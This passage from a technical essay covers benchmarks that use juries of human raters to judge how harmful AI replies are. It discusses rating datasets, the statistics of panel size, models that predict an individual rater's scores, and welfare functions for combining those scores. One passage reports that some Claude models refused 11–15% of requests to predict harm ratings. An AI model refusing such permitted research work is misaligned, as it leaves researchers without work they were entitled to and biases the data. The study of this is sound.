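1. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each. The versions ran from 0.0, completely harmless, to 1.0, unambiguously harmful, in steps of 0.1. This gave 62,612 requests.
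2. A second model listed the harmful actions and effects that each request might lead to, such as crime or physical injury. A third listed the values, rights and duties involved, such as privacy. The makers grouped these into 16 kinds of action, 7 kinds of effect and 39 kinds of value.
3. A genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates, looked for a set of 150 with the right mix. The target was for 64% of requests to come from the middle levels, 0.4 to 0.6, and only 2% from the two extremes. Actions, effects and values were to be spread evenly, with at most two versions of the same original request.

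The raters then scored harmfulness from 0 to 100. They were told that a question about the weather in Seattle would score 0 and a question about trafficking children would score 100, and that they should use their own values in between. This is a descriptive task in Röttger and colleagues' sense, because the raters had no policy to apply.

The language model's harm levels correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, so the requests did vary in harmfulness, but the levels were far from a perfect measure of it. People disagreed most about requests at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A rater could see it as a student's question or as a request for a list of methods.

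### What explained the ratings

PluriHarms tests how well features of the requests and traits of the raters predict the 15,000 ratings. The measure is the share of variance explained, which is 0% if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average rating and 100% if they are perfect.

| Information used to predict ratings | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the request | 27.3% |
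| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater and their interactions with one another | 6.9% |

Among the request features, direct and physical dangers such as harm to children, self-harm and crime were associated with higher ratings, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones. People took psychological and social harm less seriously than the other harms in the set, but did not necessarily consider them harmless.

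The traits came from ten demographic and background questions, on topics such as education and politics, and 21 psychological measures that the researchers condensed into three. People gave higher ratings if they had more experience of online abuse or used social media more often. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ratings. Some traits also interacted, meaning that one changed the effect of another. For example, political differences in ratings were larger among people with more experience of online abuse.

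The makers interpret the 2.3% as small but meaningful. A rater's traits are the same for all 150 requests, so this model can use them only to predict that a person will rate everything a little higher or lower. The traits can't explain why one request scores 10 and another 90, and most of the variation comes from such differences. If differences between people's average ratings made up a tenth of the total variance, traits that explained 2.3% of the total would explain almost a quarter of the part they could affect.

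The less favourable reading is that these traits are a poor guide to how a person will rate things. Saakyan and colleagues avoided the makers' objection by looking only at the variation between raters. Accounting for age, gender and ethnicity reduced that variation by about 5% on average in their datasets, and so did accounting for cultural zone. Prolific, which supplied raters for PluriHarms, PRISM and DIVE, reports a similar result for people comparing chatbot replies. Each person had a stable style of judging, but age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of it.

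The PluriHarms figures should also be read with caution because the dataset's 15,000 ratings come from only 100 people, each with one set of traits. Thirteen meaningless traits assigned to those people at random would still be expected to explain about 13/99, or 13%, of the differences between their average ratings. The model accounted for differences between requests but not for each person having given 150 ratings, so its significance tests are probably too lenient. The rise from 2.3% to 6.9% is even less reliable, because the model's 24 predictors were selected from about 90 possible traits and pairs of traits.

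The best check would be to test the same predictors on new people. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues did this with other datasets and found that traits made almost no difference. PluriHarms correctly notes that its design limits what traits could explain, but its results are too uncertain to overturn their finding.

Traits can also explain a small share of the variance even when people disagree. Most of the variance is unexplained, and it includes personal reactions to particular requests, differences between requests that the listed features miss, and careless rating. Each person rated each request once, so the ratings alone can't fully separate these sources. At least some of the unexplained variance reflects stable differences between people, since language models predict a person's ratings better after seeing examples of that person's other ratings.

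Besides lacking responses, PluriHarms has narrow coverage. All the requests are in English and all the raters were in the US, so the data can't show whether an Indian or Brazilian jury would react the same way.

### Comparing the main datasets

Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset after finding that models' replies were too similar. Raters chose the best of four replies, and the researchers generated the opening replies with their method for increasing variety.

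| Dataset | Items | Raters | Countries | Main finding on group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 350 conversations; another 990 | 123; another 173 | US; US and India | Some ethnic groups agree among themselves more than others |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | Models' rankings change with raters' region |
| DIVE | 1,000 request-image pairs | 637 | US and UK | Women and Black raters report somewhat more harm |
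| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Values vary widely within each country |
| PluriHarms | 150 requests | 100 | US | Traits explain 2.3% of variance |

The group differences are mostly modest. In DIVE, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure for women compared with men was 0.55. Both gaps shrank when people rated how harmful others would find the image. In DICES, which ethnic group agrees most among themselves depends on the measure. Latine raters came first on a chance-corrected coefficient, and White raters came first on the share who chose their group's most popular answer.

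PRISM's regional differences look larger. One model ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa. However, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* shows that the top ten models changed places a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences could be due to chance.

The finding about values within countries comes from Zhang and colleagues' separate survey of 15,000 people, which used nationally representative samples from the same five countries. In every country, a substantial share of people preferred replies from each of the four combinations of secular or traditional values with survival or self-expression values. Averages by country would hide most of this variety. The models' own English replies were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

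In DICES, experts were stricter than ordinary raters. The expert labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations, with 30% unsafe only according to the expert and 4% only according to the crowd. In DIVE, the trained raters were more lenient than the ordinary raters, at least on bias, though this is partly due to how the images were selected.

Some questions produce little or no difference between demographic groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose the better of two actions in various situations, with ten raters per situation. Every demographic group was about equally inclined to favour actions showing a given trait. Individuals could still disagree a great deal, because this result compares only group averages.

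Each dataset lacks something a jury benchmark needs. Community Alignment comes closest to having a common test, with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 requests and a median of 26 conversations per rater. But its raters picked a favourite instead of scoring each reply, so their answers don't show how much worse they found the others. PRISM's ratings do record how strongly people felt. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM for experiments on personalised models because few datasets link people's profiles to their ratings.

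Public leaderboards that report results by group are rarer than datasets that keep each person's ratings. The clearest example is HUMAINE, for which Prolific's *Leaderboards* page lists results for 27 models across 22 demographic groups. Petrova and colleagues, who work at Prolific, found that age was the main source of disagreement between groups. This is compatible with Prolific's figure of 1% for individuals, because personal differences mostly cancel out when a large group's ratings are averaged.

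### The precision of a small group

A benchmark that reports results by group needs enough people in each group. Suppose a share p of some population would call a reply harmful, and a benchmark asks n of its members at random. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap between the sample's share and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a population is evenly split, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 raters (0.5/√100) and about 18 points with eight (0.5/√8). A panel of eight could therefore easily report anything from 15% to 85%. If two populations are both evenly split, the difference between panels of eight from each has a standard error of 25 points.

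PluriHarms has 100 raters, so a group that makes up 8% of them has only eight members. DIVE has about 32 ratings per image divided among five ethnic groups, or about six per group. When a group's ratings are evenly split, the standard error is about 20 percentage points.

This affects DIVE's search for images that one group would probably flag as unsafe and everyone else would probably pass. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from the group and five from the other raters, and kept the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half the draws. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, they kept between 24 and 28 each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters. But redrawing ratings from the same six or so people doesn't show how six others from the group would have rated an image. Some images would be kept by chance, and comparing the counts with those for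 random groups of the same size would show how many.

### More items or more raters

A developer with money for 2,500 ratings could buy five ratings on each of 500 items, or 100 on each of 25. Most benchmarks have between one and five raters per item, according to the technology news site DIGIT. *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, a 2023 paper, proposed choosing the number of raters by calculating how much the model's responses and the raters' judgments vary.

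Two studies from 2024 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating a set of documents once each with rating half as many twice each. Single ratings produced more stable rankings of systems, so it advises spending the money on more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) split 2,500 ratings in different ways and found that using as many as 100 raters per item could make a significance test more sensitive.

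The right answer depends partly on whether the same people rate everything. Take a crossed design with N items and K raters, and suppose the developer wants a model's average score. The square of its standard error is

σ<sub>item</sub>²/N + σ<sub>rater</sub>²/K + σ<sub>rest</sub>²/(NK)

Here σ<sub>item</sub> is how much items differ in their average score, σ<sub>rater</sub> is how much people differ in overall harshness, and σ<sub>rest</sub> covers everything else, all as standard deviations. More items reduce the first term but do nothing for the second, since 500 items rated by five unusually harsh people will still get harsh scores. If the three values are 20, 10 and 20 points on a 100-point scale, a budget of 2,500 ratings gives these results:

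| Raters | Items | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 4.6 points |
| 25 | 100 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 25 | 4.1 points |

The best split in this example is 25 raters and 100 items. If a different person gave each of the 2,500 ratings, each on a different item, individual harshness would average out and the error would fall to 0.6 points. That design estimates an average well, but it doesn't work for a jury because nobody could compare two jurors or find a fixed minority. When the same jurors score two models on the same items, their general harshness cancels out of the comparison, leaving only how much they differ in which model they favour.

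The 2024 study with the 2,500-rating budget also found that extra raters help more when a benchmark measures the size of the error on each item than when it only counts which of two models wins each item. With win counts, extra raters help less because small changes in an item's average often don't change the winner.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a later study in which researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology looked for the best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item under different conditions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that three to five raters per item are too few, that at least ten are needed, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer divides them well. Benchmarks that use a majority vote do best with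 many items and few raters per item, while those that measure the full range of opinion need more raters per item.

A jury benchmark probably needs more than ten raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) repeated this kind of analysis while tracking each rater's behaviour across items. For one measure of error, the best number of raters per item in DICES rose from 40 to 100. This matches the formula, because a rater's harshness enters the calculation only if the analyst knows which ratings came from the same person.

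Collecting enough ratings is expensive. Raters for DIVE received $22.50 each for about 50 ratings, or 45 cents per rating, and raters for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour. A developer who wants a standard error of 5 points for each of ten groups needs 100 people per group. If each person rates 100 replies, that makes 100,000 ratings, which would cost $45,000 at DIVE's rate. The developer would have to pay that again for every new model whose replies the jury hadn't seen.

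## Predicting how a juror would rate something new

Jurors haven't seen a new model's responses, so a benchmark's makers must either pay for new ratings or predict them. To predict them, they need a juror function for each person, which estimates how that person would rate a response. A model judge, by contrast, rates responses without representing anyone in particular.

### From a comment to one person's rating

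Gordon and colleagues modelled their 2022 jury system on the recommender systems that suggest films. A film service usually has other viewers' ratings of a film before it suggests it to someone new. But nobody has rated a new comment, so a jury system has to compare the comment's text with comments that people have already rated.

The system learned from 107,620 social media comments, each with five ratings on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The ratings came from 17,280 people, who each rated at least 20 comments. The system represents a comment's text, the person rating it and that person's groups as separate lists of numbers.

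BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns each comment into a list of numbers, and comments with similar content get similar lists. Each rater also has a list of 32 numbers, which start out random and are adjusted during training to help predict that person's ratings. Each group, such as women or people with a certain level of education, also has a list, learned from all its members' ratings. The group lists help when a person has rated only a few comments, and the personal list captures how that person differs from their groups.

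The system joins the lists and feeds them into a network with two parts. One part multiplies the numbers together, so it can learn that a particular person reacts strongly to a particular kind of comment. The other is an ordinary neural network that can pick up less regular patterns. Together they produce one predicted rating.

A simplified example shows why the multiplication is useful. Suppose two numbers describe a comment, 0.2 for threats and 0.9 for swearing. Two raters are equally sensitive to threats (3), but their sensitivity to swearing is 0.5 and 2. Their predicted ratings are

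0.2 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05

0.2 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4

The same comment is barely toxic to one juror and fairly toxic to the other. The real system uses many more numbers, and nobody decides in advance what they mean.

### From predicted ratings to a verdict

Once the system can predict anyone's rating, it can score a response using the randomly drawn juries described earlier. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and the final score is the median of these averages.

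Suppose five juries give a comment mean ratings of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.8, and any score above 1 counts as toxic. The median is 1.1, so the comment is toxic. The verdict is close because only three of the five juries exceed the threshold.

The mean of the five scores is 1.34, raised mostly by the last jury's 2.8. If that 2.8 came from a few bad predictions and should have been 1.3, the mean would fall to 1.04 while the median would stay at 1.1. But if it should have been 0.8, the median would fall to 0.9 and the verdict would change.

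Gordon and colleagues say that the median protects against bad predictions for a few jurors, but works less well against errors that affect most or all of them. If the system underestimates how offensive everyone finds a new slur, all five means will be too low, and so will their median.

### How accurate the predictions are

The test compared three systems on 5,000 comments that were not in the training data, measuring the average distance between a person's predicted and actual ratings. The standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90 points. A version of the jury system that modeled groups but not individuals was off by 0.81, and the full system was off by 0.61.

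More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which fits the findings of Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues.

Some of the improvement may come from learning who is harsh and who is lenient. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work on the same data in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater made predictions far more accurate. They didn't test a version of their system that does only this. This matters for a benchmark because a juror function that only learned that someone gives low scores would rank every pair of responses the same way as the average juror.

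The full system's errors were also more even across groups.

| Raters | Standard classifier | Full jury system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The gap between Black and White raters shrank from 0.25 points to 0.05. The full system's advantage was even larger on the diverse juries that moderators designed, where it was off by 0.62 points per juror, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

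Predictions for a whole jury are more accurate than predictions for one juror, since errors about individuals partly cancel. No comment in the dataset had 12 ratings, so the researchers used 550 comments with ten ratings each and treated each comment's raters as its jury. The full system's predicted mean was off by 0.27 points on average. The standard classifier, which has no information about who rated a comment, was off by 0.41.

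If the ten errors were independent, the jury's error would be about 0.2 points (0.61/√10). The actual error is higher, which suggests predictions for different jurors tend to be wrong in the same direction, although these 550 comments could also have been unusually hard.

### Showing a language model someone's past ratings

A newer approach is to put some of a person's past ratings and the new item into a language model's prompt, then have the model predict the person's rating of that item. This is called in-context learning. The model learns how the person rates from the examples, without any change to its parameters, so adding a juror requires only some of their ratings.

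The LeWiDi 2025 competition tested this approach against others in its task of predicting each rater's answers. The winning system, by Sorensen and Choi, used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. Their prompt described the task and gave some demographic details about the rater, followed by as many of that person's ratings as would fit, usually 16 to 35. They had trained the model first on more than 40 other datasets and then on each of the competition's four.

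They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In the table, lower scores are better. The irony and inference scores are error rates, and the other two are average distances as a share of the rating scale.

| Task | Raters | Always the most common label | Full system | No demographic details | Only one past rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
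| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 |

Cutting the past ratings to one made predictions worse on every task, while leaving out the demographic details made almost no difference.

On irony, the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have been wrong 31.6% of the time. The second-placed system was statistically tied with that rule. So winning this competition doesn't necessarily mean a system predicts individuals well.

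Another team, twinhter, got the best results on the last two tasks, with error scores of 0.080 and 0.124. It trained a smaller model on every pairing of a text with a rater, and also used the raters' written explanations. These datasets have only four raters, who each rated hundreds of items. A benchmark with hundreds of jurors is unlikely to have that much material on each of them.

The runner-up used no training. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten of each person's past ratings, choosing either ratings of texts similar to the new one or a mix that reflected how often the person used each rating. Similar texts worked slightly better for irony, and the mix worked slightly better for sarcasm.

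The language models in their experiments could imitate quite specific habits of individual raters. One rater in the paraphrase task used the score 0 much more often than the others, and the models tended to do the same when predicting that rater's scores. They never predicted 0 for two others who rarely used it. But the models often predicted that everyone would agree on texts that looked straightforward, when people had disagreed. In one exchange, someone reminisces about the old Indian coins that could once buy a day's food, and gets the reply "How old are you?" More than half of the raters considered the reply ironic, although nothing in the post obviously calls for irony.

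The competition's scoring can also reward cautious guesses. Suppose a system gives a 45% chance that a juror will rate a text 1, a 15% chance of 3 and a 40% chance of 5. The median, 3, has the smallest expected distance from the juror's actual rating, even though it is the least likely of the three. Sorensen and Choi therefore submitted medians on the two tasks with rating scales. This makes sense for the competition, but a benchmark that used the median as the juror's score would record a neutral reaction from someone who will probably love or hate the response.

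Leonardelli and colleagues also note that every rater in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well systems predict people they have no ratings from. Demographic traits barely helped predict such people's ratings in the experiments by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, so a new juror probably has to rate some items before anyone can predict their other ratings.

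### A person's own ratings or everyone's average

All 100 raters in *PluriHarms* scored the same 150 requests, so researchers can compare predictions for one person with predictions for a typical person. *PluriHarms* gave language models the ratings for 100 requests and had them predict the ratings for the other 50. In one condition the models saw a single person's ratings, and in the other they saw the average of everyone's.

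On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average error was 0.195 with a person's own ratings and 0.256 with averaged ratings. These equal 19.5 and 25.6 points on the raters' 100-point scale.

According to its appendix, *PluriHarms* got the 0.256 figure by calculating the error for each rater separately and then averaging across raters. This is different from the error in predicting the average rating. A model that had seen averaged ratings gave one score per request, and that score served as its prediction for 100 people with different opinions. If two people rate a request 20 and 80, any single score between those numbers will be off by 30 points on average.

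Part of the error in the averaged condition is therefore unavoidable. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) list the lower bound as 0.2057 in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*. GPT-5's error of 0.256 is only about 0.05 above that. Its error in the personal condition was 0.195, lower than any single score per request could have achieved, although the margin is about as large as the statistical uncertainty.

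By September 2026, newer models had widened that margin.

| System | Shown the person's own ratings | Shown averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5 | 0.195 | 0.256 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.188 | 0.233 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.176 | 0.228 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.171 | 0.234 |
| Kimi K3, with reasoning | 0.168 | 0.235 |

Shi and colleagues also trained a small model, SubJudge, which has 9 billion parameters and reached 0.166. To create its training data, they had five language models compare how one person would rate two requests, or how two people would rate the same request. They turned these comparisons into a ranking with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and trained SubJudge to reproduce it. The difference between SubJudge and Kimi K3 is too small to be reliable, but SubJudge is much cheaper to run. It produced about four scores a second on one graphics processor, so the 100,000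 ratings that would cost $45,000 from people would take it about seven hours, or somewhat longer with lengthy descriptions of each person.

Another option is to predict ratings from a written value profile. GPT-4.1 read a person's 100 ratings, listed the values and beliefs that might explain them, and then predicted new ratings from that list alone. Its error was 0.233, compared with 0.196 when it saw the ratings themselves, so the profile left out a lot of useful information. But a juror could read and correct a profile, which might be worth some loss of accuracy. *PluriHarms* didn't test whether corrections help.

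Safety filters were far worse at predicting jurors' ratings. WildGuard, a model that classifies requests as harmful or harmless, had an error of 0.403 when the researchers treated its yes-or-no answers as ratings, compared with 0.386 for random numbers. Using its probabilities instead reduced the error to 0.364, slightly better than random.

Some models refused to make predictions about harmful requests. Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3%. Benchmark designers can't treat these as random gaps, because the missing predictions are likely to be for the most sensitive requests.

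A juror may not need to rate 100 requests first. In further tests with only 10 or 20 past ratings, choosing requests similar to the new one gave better predictions than choosing at random, but the advantage disappeared with 50 ratings.

Even the best systems are off by about 17 points out of 100, and some of that error comes from the raters, because no juror function can predict a purely random slip. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared each person's ratings of paired requests that the paper treats as equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings were too far apart to count as consistent. Inconsistency may not explain all of these cases. The figure was highest for a pair about a nuclear reactor, where the average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, so many people probably saw a real difference between the two requests.

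### Predictions for people who disagree

A model's average error can hide large differences in how well it predicts each person's ratings. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets to find out whose ratings are hardest to predict. They considered whether it was people who often disagree with others or people who have given few ratings.

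They first calculated how often each rater differed from the others. If someone calls a text toxic and three of the four other people who rated it don't, that person's disagreement score for the text is 0.75. The rater's overall score is the average across texts. The researchers also recorded the share of texts that each person had not rated, then estimated how both measures relate to an algorithm's error:

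E = α + 0.025D + 0.001S + γC

E is the average squared error for one person, as a share of the largest possible squared error. D is the person's disagreement score and S is the share of texts they left unrated, both in standard deviations from the average for their dataset. The constant α accounts for differences in error across datasets and algorithms, and the last term adjusts for the number of test ratings from each person.

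The coefficient for disagreement, 0.025, is clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.033. On a 100-point scale, the squared error rises by 250 for each standard deviation of disagreement. Suppose predictions for an average rater are typically off by 20 points, a squared error of 400. For someone two standard deviations above average in disagreement, the squared error would be 900, so predictions would typically be off by 30 points.

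The result held when the researchers left out each family of algorithms in turn. This check is useful because some of the algorithms predict averages, so they are bound to do worse for people who differ from the average.

The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference, whereas in the LeWiDi result, removing past ratings made predictions much worse. The two studies used different algorithms and made different comparisons. Sorensen and Choi took examples away from the same raters, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people who happened to have rated more or fewer texts. Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the effect of removing someone's data, and their results don't show that a benchmark can safely collect fewer ratings from its jurors.

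A high disagreement score can have several causes. A careless rater who answers at random will disagree with others a lot, and their answers can't be predicted. A member of a consistent minority will also disagree a lot but may be fairly easy to predict, because an algorithm can learn from the rest of that minority. A person with stable but unique views has no similar raters for the algorithm to learn from. The study doesn't separate these people, so some of the extra error may come from carelessness.

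Lowmanstone and colleagues also didn't prompt language models with people's past ratings. In preliminary experiments, they had found language models too expensive and no better than the other methods. Newer models given many examples might do better for people with unusual views, but other results suggest the problem may remain. The language models in the DeMeVa experiments often predicted agreement where people disagreed. Similarly, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, found that ratings of offensive and hateful language were harder to predict when raters split into opposing sides, and that models often underestimated how opposed the ratings were.

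The even errors across racial groups in the 2022 jury system don't settle the question either, because a system could be equally accurate for Black and White raters on average while doing badly for the dissenters within each group. Gordon and colleagues warn that a recommender-style system may treat similar people as identical and erase unusual perspectives, which could give its users false confidence that they have considered those perspectives.

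### How a correct average can hide dissent

When an algorithm has little information about someone, it tends to predict something close to what other people would say. This usually reduces the average error, but in a jury benchmark it makes disagreement look smaller than it is.

Six jurors give the sharp wedding joke from earlier a 5, and four give it a 1. Suppose the juror functions predict that each juror's score will be halfway between their real score and the average of 3.4. A third joke is bland, and all ten jurors give it a 2.

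| | Sharp joke, real scores | Sharp joke, predicted scores | Bland joke, real and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors 1–6 | 5 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Jurors 7–10 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |

The predicted mean is exactly right, so a benchmark that uses the mean gives the same result with predicted scores as with real ones. A benchmark that uses the lowest score would pick the wrong joke. The lowest real score is 2 for the bland joke and 1 for the sharp joke, so the bland joke should win. But the lowest predicted score is 2 for the bland joke and 2.2 for the sharp joke, so the sharp joke wins although four of the ten jurors can't stand it.

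Checking the jury's mean would not reveal the problem. The 2022 system's error of 0.27 for whole juries is good evidence that it can estimate an average, but little evidence that it can identify the least satisfied jurors. Anyone building a benchmark that gives those jurors extra weight needs to check the individual predictions, especially the low ones.

Evaluators also need to check the predictions on the kind of material they plan to score. The tests described here used comments, requests and short texts from the same datasets as the training examples. None used replies from a model that appeared after the jurors gave their ratings. A new model might write in a different style or raise objections that earlier models didn't, so the jurors' old ratings may not predict their reactions well.

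The makers could check the predictions directly by having 100 jurors each score 20 of the new model's replies. At DIVE's rate, those 2,000 ratings would cost only $900. The makers could use the jurors' earlier ratings to find the 25 who disagree with others most often, then compare the prediction errors for those 25 with the errors for everyone else. If the predictions are much worse for the dissenters, the makers could collect real ratings from them and use predictions only for the other jurors.

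## Combining the jurors' scores

Once a benchmark's makers have a score from every juror, real or predicted, they need a welfare function to combine the scores into one number. Which function they choose can matter as much as who is on the jury. In the example below, six people score three replies, and each reply wins under at least one reasonable function.

### From the average to the lowest score

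Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of welfare functions with one setting, α (alpha), the inequality aversion. If j<sub>1</sub>, …, j<sub>n</sub> are the jurors' scores, then

w<sub>α</sub> = ((j<sub>1</sub><sup>1−α</sup> + … + j<sub>n</sub><sup>1−α</sup>) / n)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

The formula raises each score to the power 1 − α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/(1 − α). At α = 0, this gives the ordinary average. At α = 1, the second exponent would be 1/0, so Sorensen and colleagues use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

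Raising α gives more weight to jurors who give low scores. Suppose one juror gives a reply 5 and another gives it 10. A small increase in the first juror's score raises w<sub>α</sub> by (10/5)<sup>α</sup> times as much as an equal increase in the second's. The two increases count equally at α = 0, but the first counts twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2.

The scores have to be positive. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however much the other jurors like the reply, and at higher settings the formula would divide by zero. With negative scores, the formula may have no meaningful answer.

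### Six jurors and three replies

Six jurors score three replies to the same request, and 10 is the best possible score.

| | Each of jurors 1–4 | Juror 5 | Juror 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Reply B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reply C | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Most jurors love response A, but two hate it. Everyone finds B fairly good. Four jurors find C mediocre, and the other two find it perfect.

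| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (first choices) | 4 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Average (α = 0) | 6.5 | 6 | 6.67 | C |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.86 | 6 | 6.30 | C |
| α = 2 | 3.09 | 6 | 6 | B and C tie |
| α = 10 | 1.22 | 6 | 5.23 | B |
| Lowest score | 1 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Jurors scoring above 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | B |

C wins when α is below 2, and B wins when it is above 2. A never wins, although four of the six jurors prefer it to both others. A benchmark's makers could publish this crossover point so that readers who disagree about α can see whether their disagreement affects the result.

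The last row uses another rule that Sorensen and colleagues mention, which counts the jurors whose score is above a cut-off. It's easy to explain, but the winner can depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, B wins because all six jurors score it above 5. With a cut-off of 6, no juror scores B high enough, and A wins with four jurors. With a cut-off of 9, C wins with two.

The scale's starting point also affects the result. Suppose the makers add one point to every score, perhaps to remove zeros from a scale of 0 to 10. At α = 2, B would then score 7 and C would score 7.07, so C would win instead of tying. C's high and low scores are still five points apart, but their ratio has fallen from 10/5 to 11/6, so the low scores get less extra weight. The makers therefore have to choose the scale's starting point along with α.

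### When jurors use the scale differently

These results assume that a score of 5 from one juror means the same as a score of 5 from another. Suppose jurors 5 and 6 feel the same as before, but use the scale more cautiously and give every reply half the score.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (first choices) | 4 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Average | 6.25 | 5 | 5 | A |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | C |

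The reply with the highest average changes from C to A, and the reply with the highest minimum score changes from B to C, although nobody has changed their mind. Only the majority vote stays the same, because halving a person's scores doesn't change which reply they like best.

The average and the lowest score depend on different kinds of comparability between jurors. If jurors 1–4 had given every reply one point more than in the original scores, each reply's average would rise by 0.67, so the order by average would stay the same. But C's lowest score would rise from 5 to 6, level with B's. Ranking by average therefore requires a one-point difference to mean the same thing for every juror, while ranking by lowest score requires the same number to stand for the same level of satisfaction. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) credits economists with working out which rules are possible under each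 degree of comparability.

Even knowing all of someone's preferences wouldn't tell us which scale they are using. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that if a person's preferences between language models follow certain standard assumptions, many sets of scores represent those preferences equally well. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every score for a given request, doesn't change which model the person prefers. The original and halved scores of jurors 5 and 6 therefore represent each juror's preferences equally well.

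Economists have argued for decades about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), Kenneth Arrow rejected such comparisons in 1951, and later work that assumed them did not settle when they are justified.

One person's scores can also mislead if the steps on the scale are uneven. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that averaging ratings can reverse the rater's true preference between two systems. Suppose a juror's true satisfaction is 2.1 and 3.1 with one model's two replies, and 3 with both of another model's replies. If the juror rounds up, the first model gets a 3 and a 4, which average 3.5, and the second averages 3, even though the juror was more satisfied with the second model, by a true average of 3 to 2.6.

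Training jurors to use the scale in the same way can reduce these problems. In the human evaluation for *DARC* (2026), raters first scored a shared set of examples and got feedback on how to interpret the scoring guide, then rated responses from 0 to 10. *PluriHarms* used a lighter method, describing one request that should score 0 and another that should score 100. Feedback is riskier for a jury because it may teach jurors to agree about the responses as well as about what the numbers mean.

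Another remedy is to rescale each person's scores so that their favourite reply gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. This cancels the halving completely, and A wins with an average of 0.67, against 0.34 for B and 0.33 for C. But it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. In the original scores, that gap was four points for jurors 1–4 and eight or nine for jurors 5 and 6. If jurors 5 and 6 did care twice as much, rescaling discards that information.

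Checking how people use a scale is easier than correcting for it. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes measures of how strongly different groups' scores respond to the severity of harmful content, and applies them to two datasets rated from 0 to 4. But if one group's scores rise more slowly with severity, we can't tell from the scores alone whether its members are using a narrower part of the scale or see less difference between the items.

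For these reasons, small differences in welfare scores are unreliable. C scored only 0.17 points higher than A on the original average, and differences in how people use a scale could plausibly produce a much larger gap.

### Majorities, extreme scores and vetoes

Sorensen and colleagues warn that some welfare functions could allow a tyranny of the majority. Response A wins the majority vote even though jurors 5 and 6 score it 2 and 1. If those two are a fixed minority, they will lose on every request.

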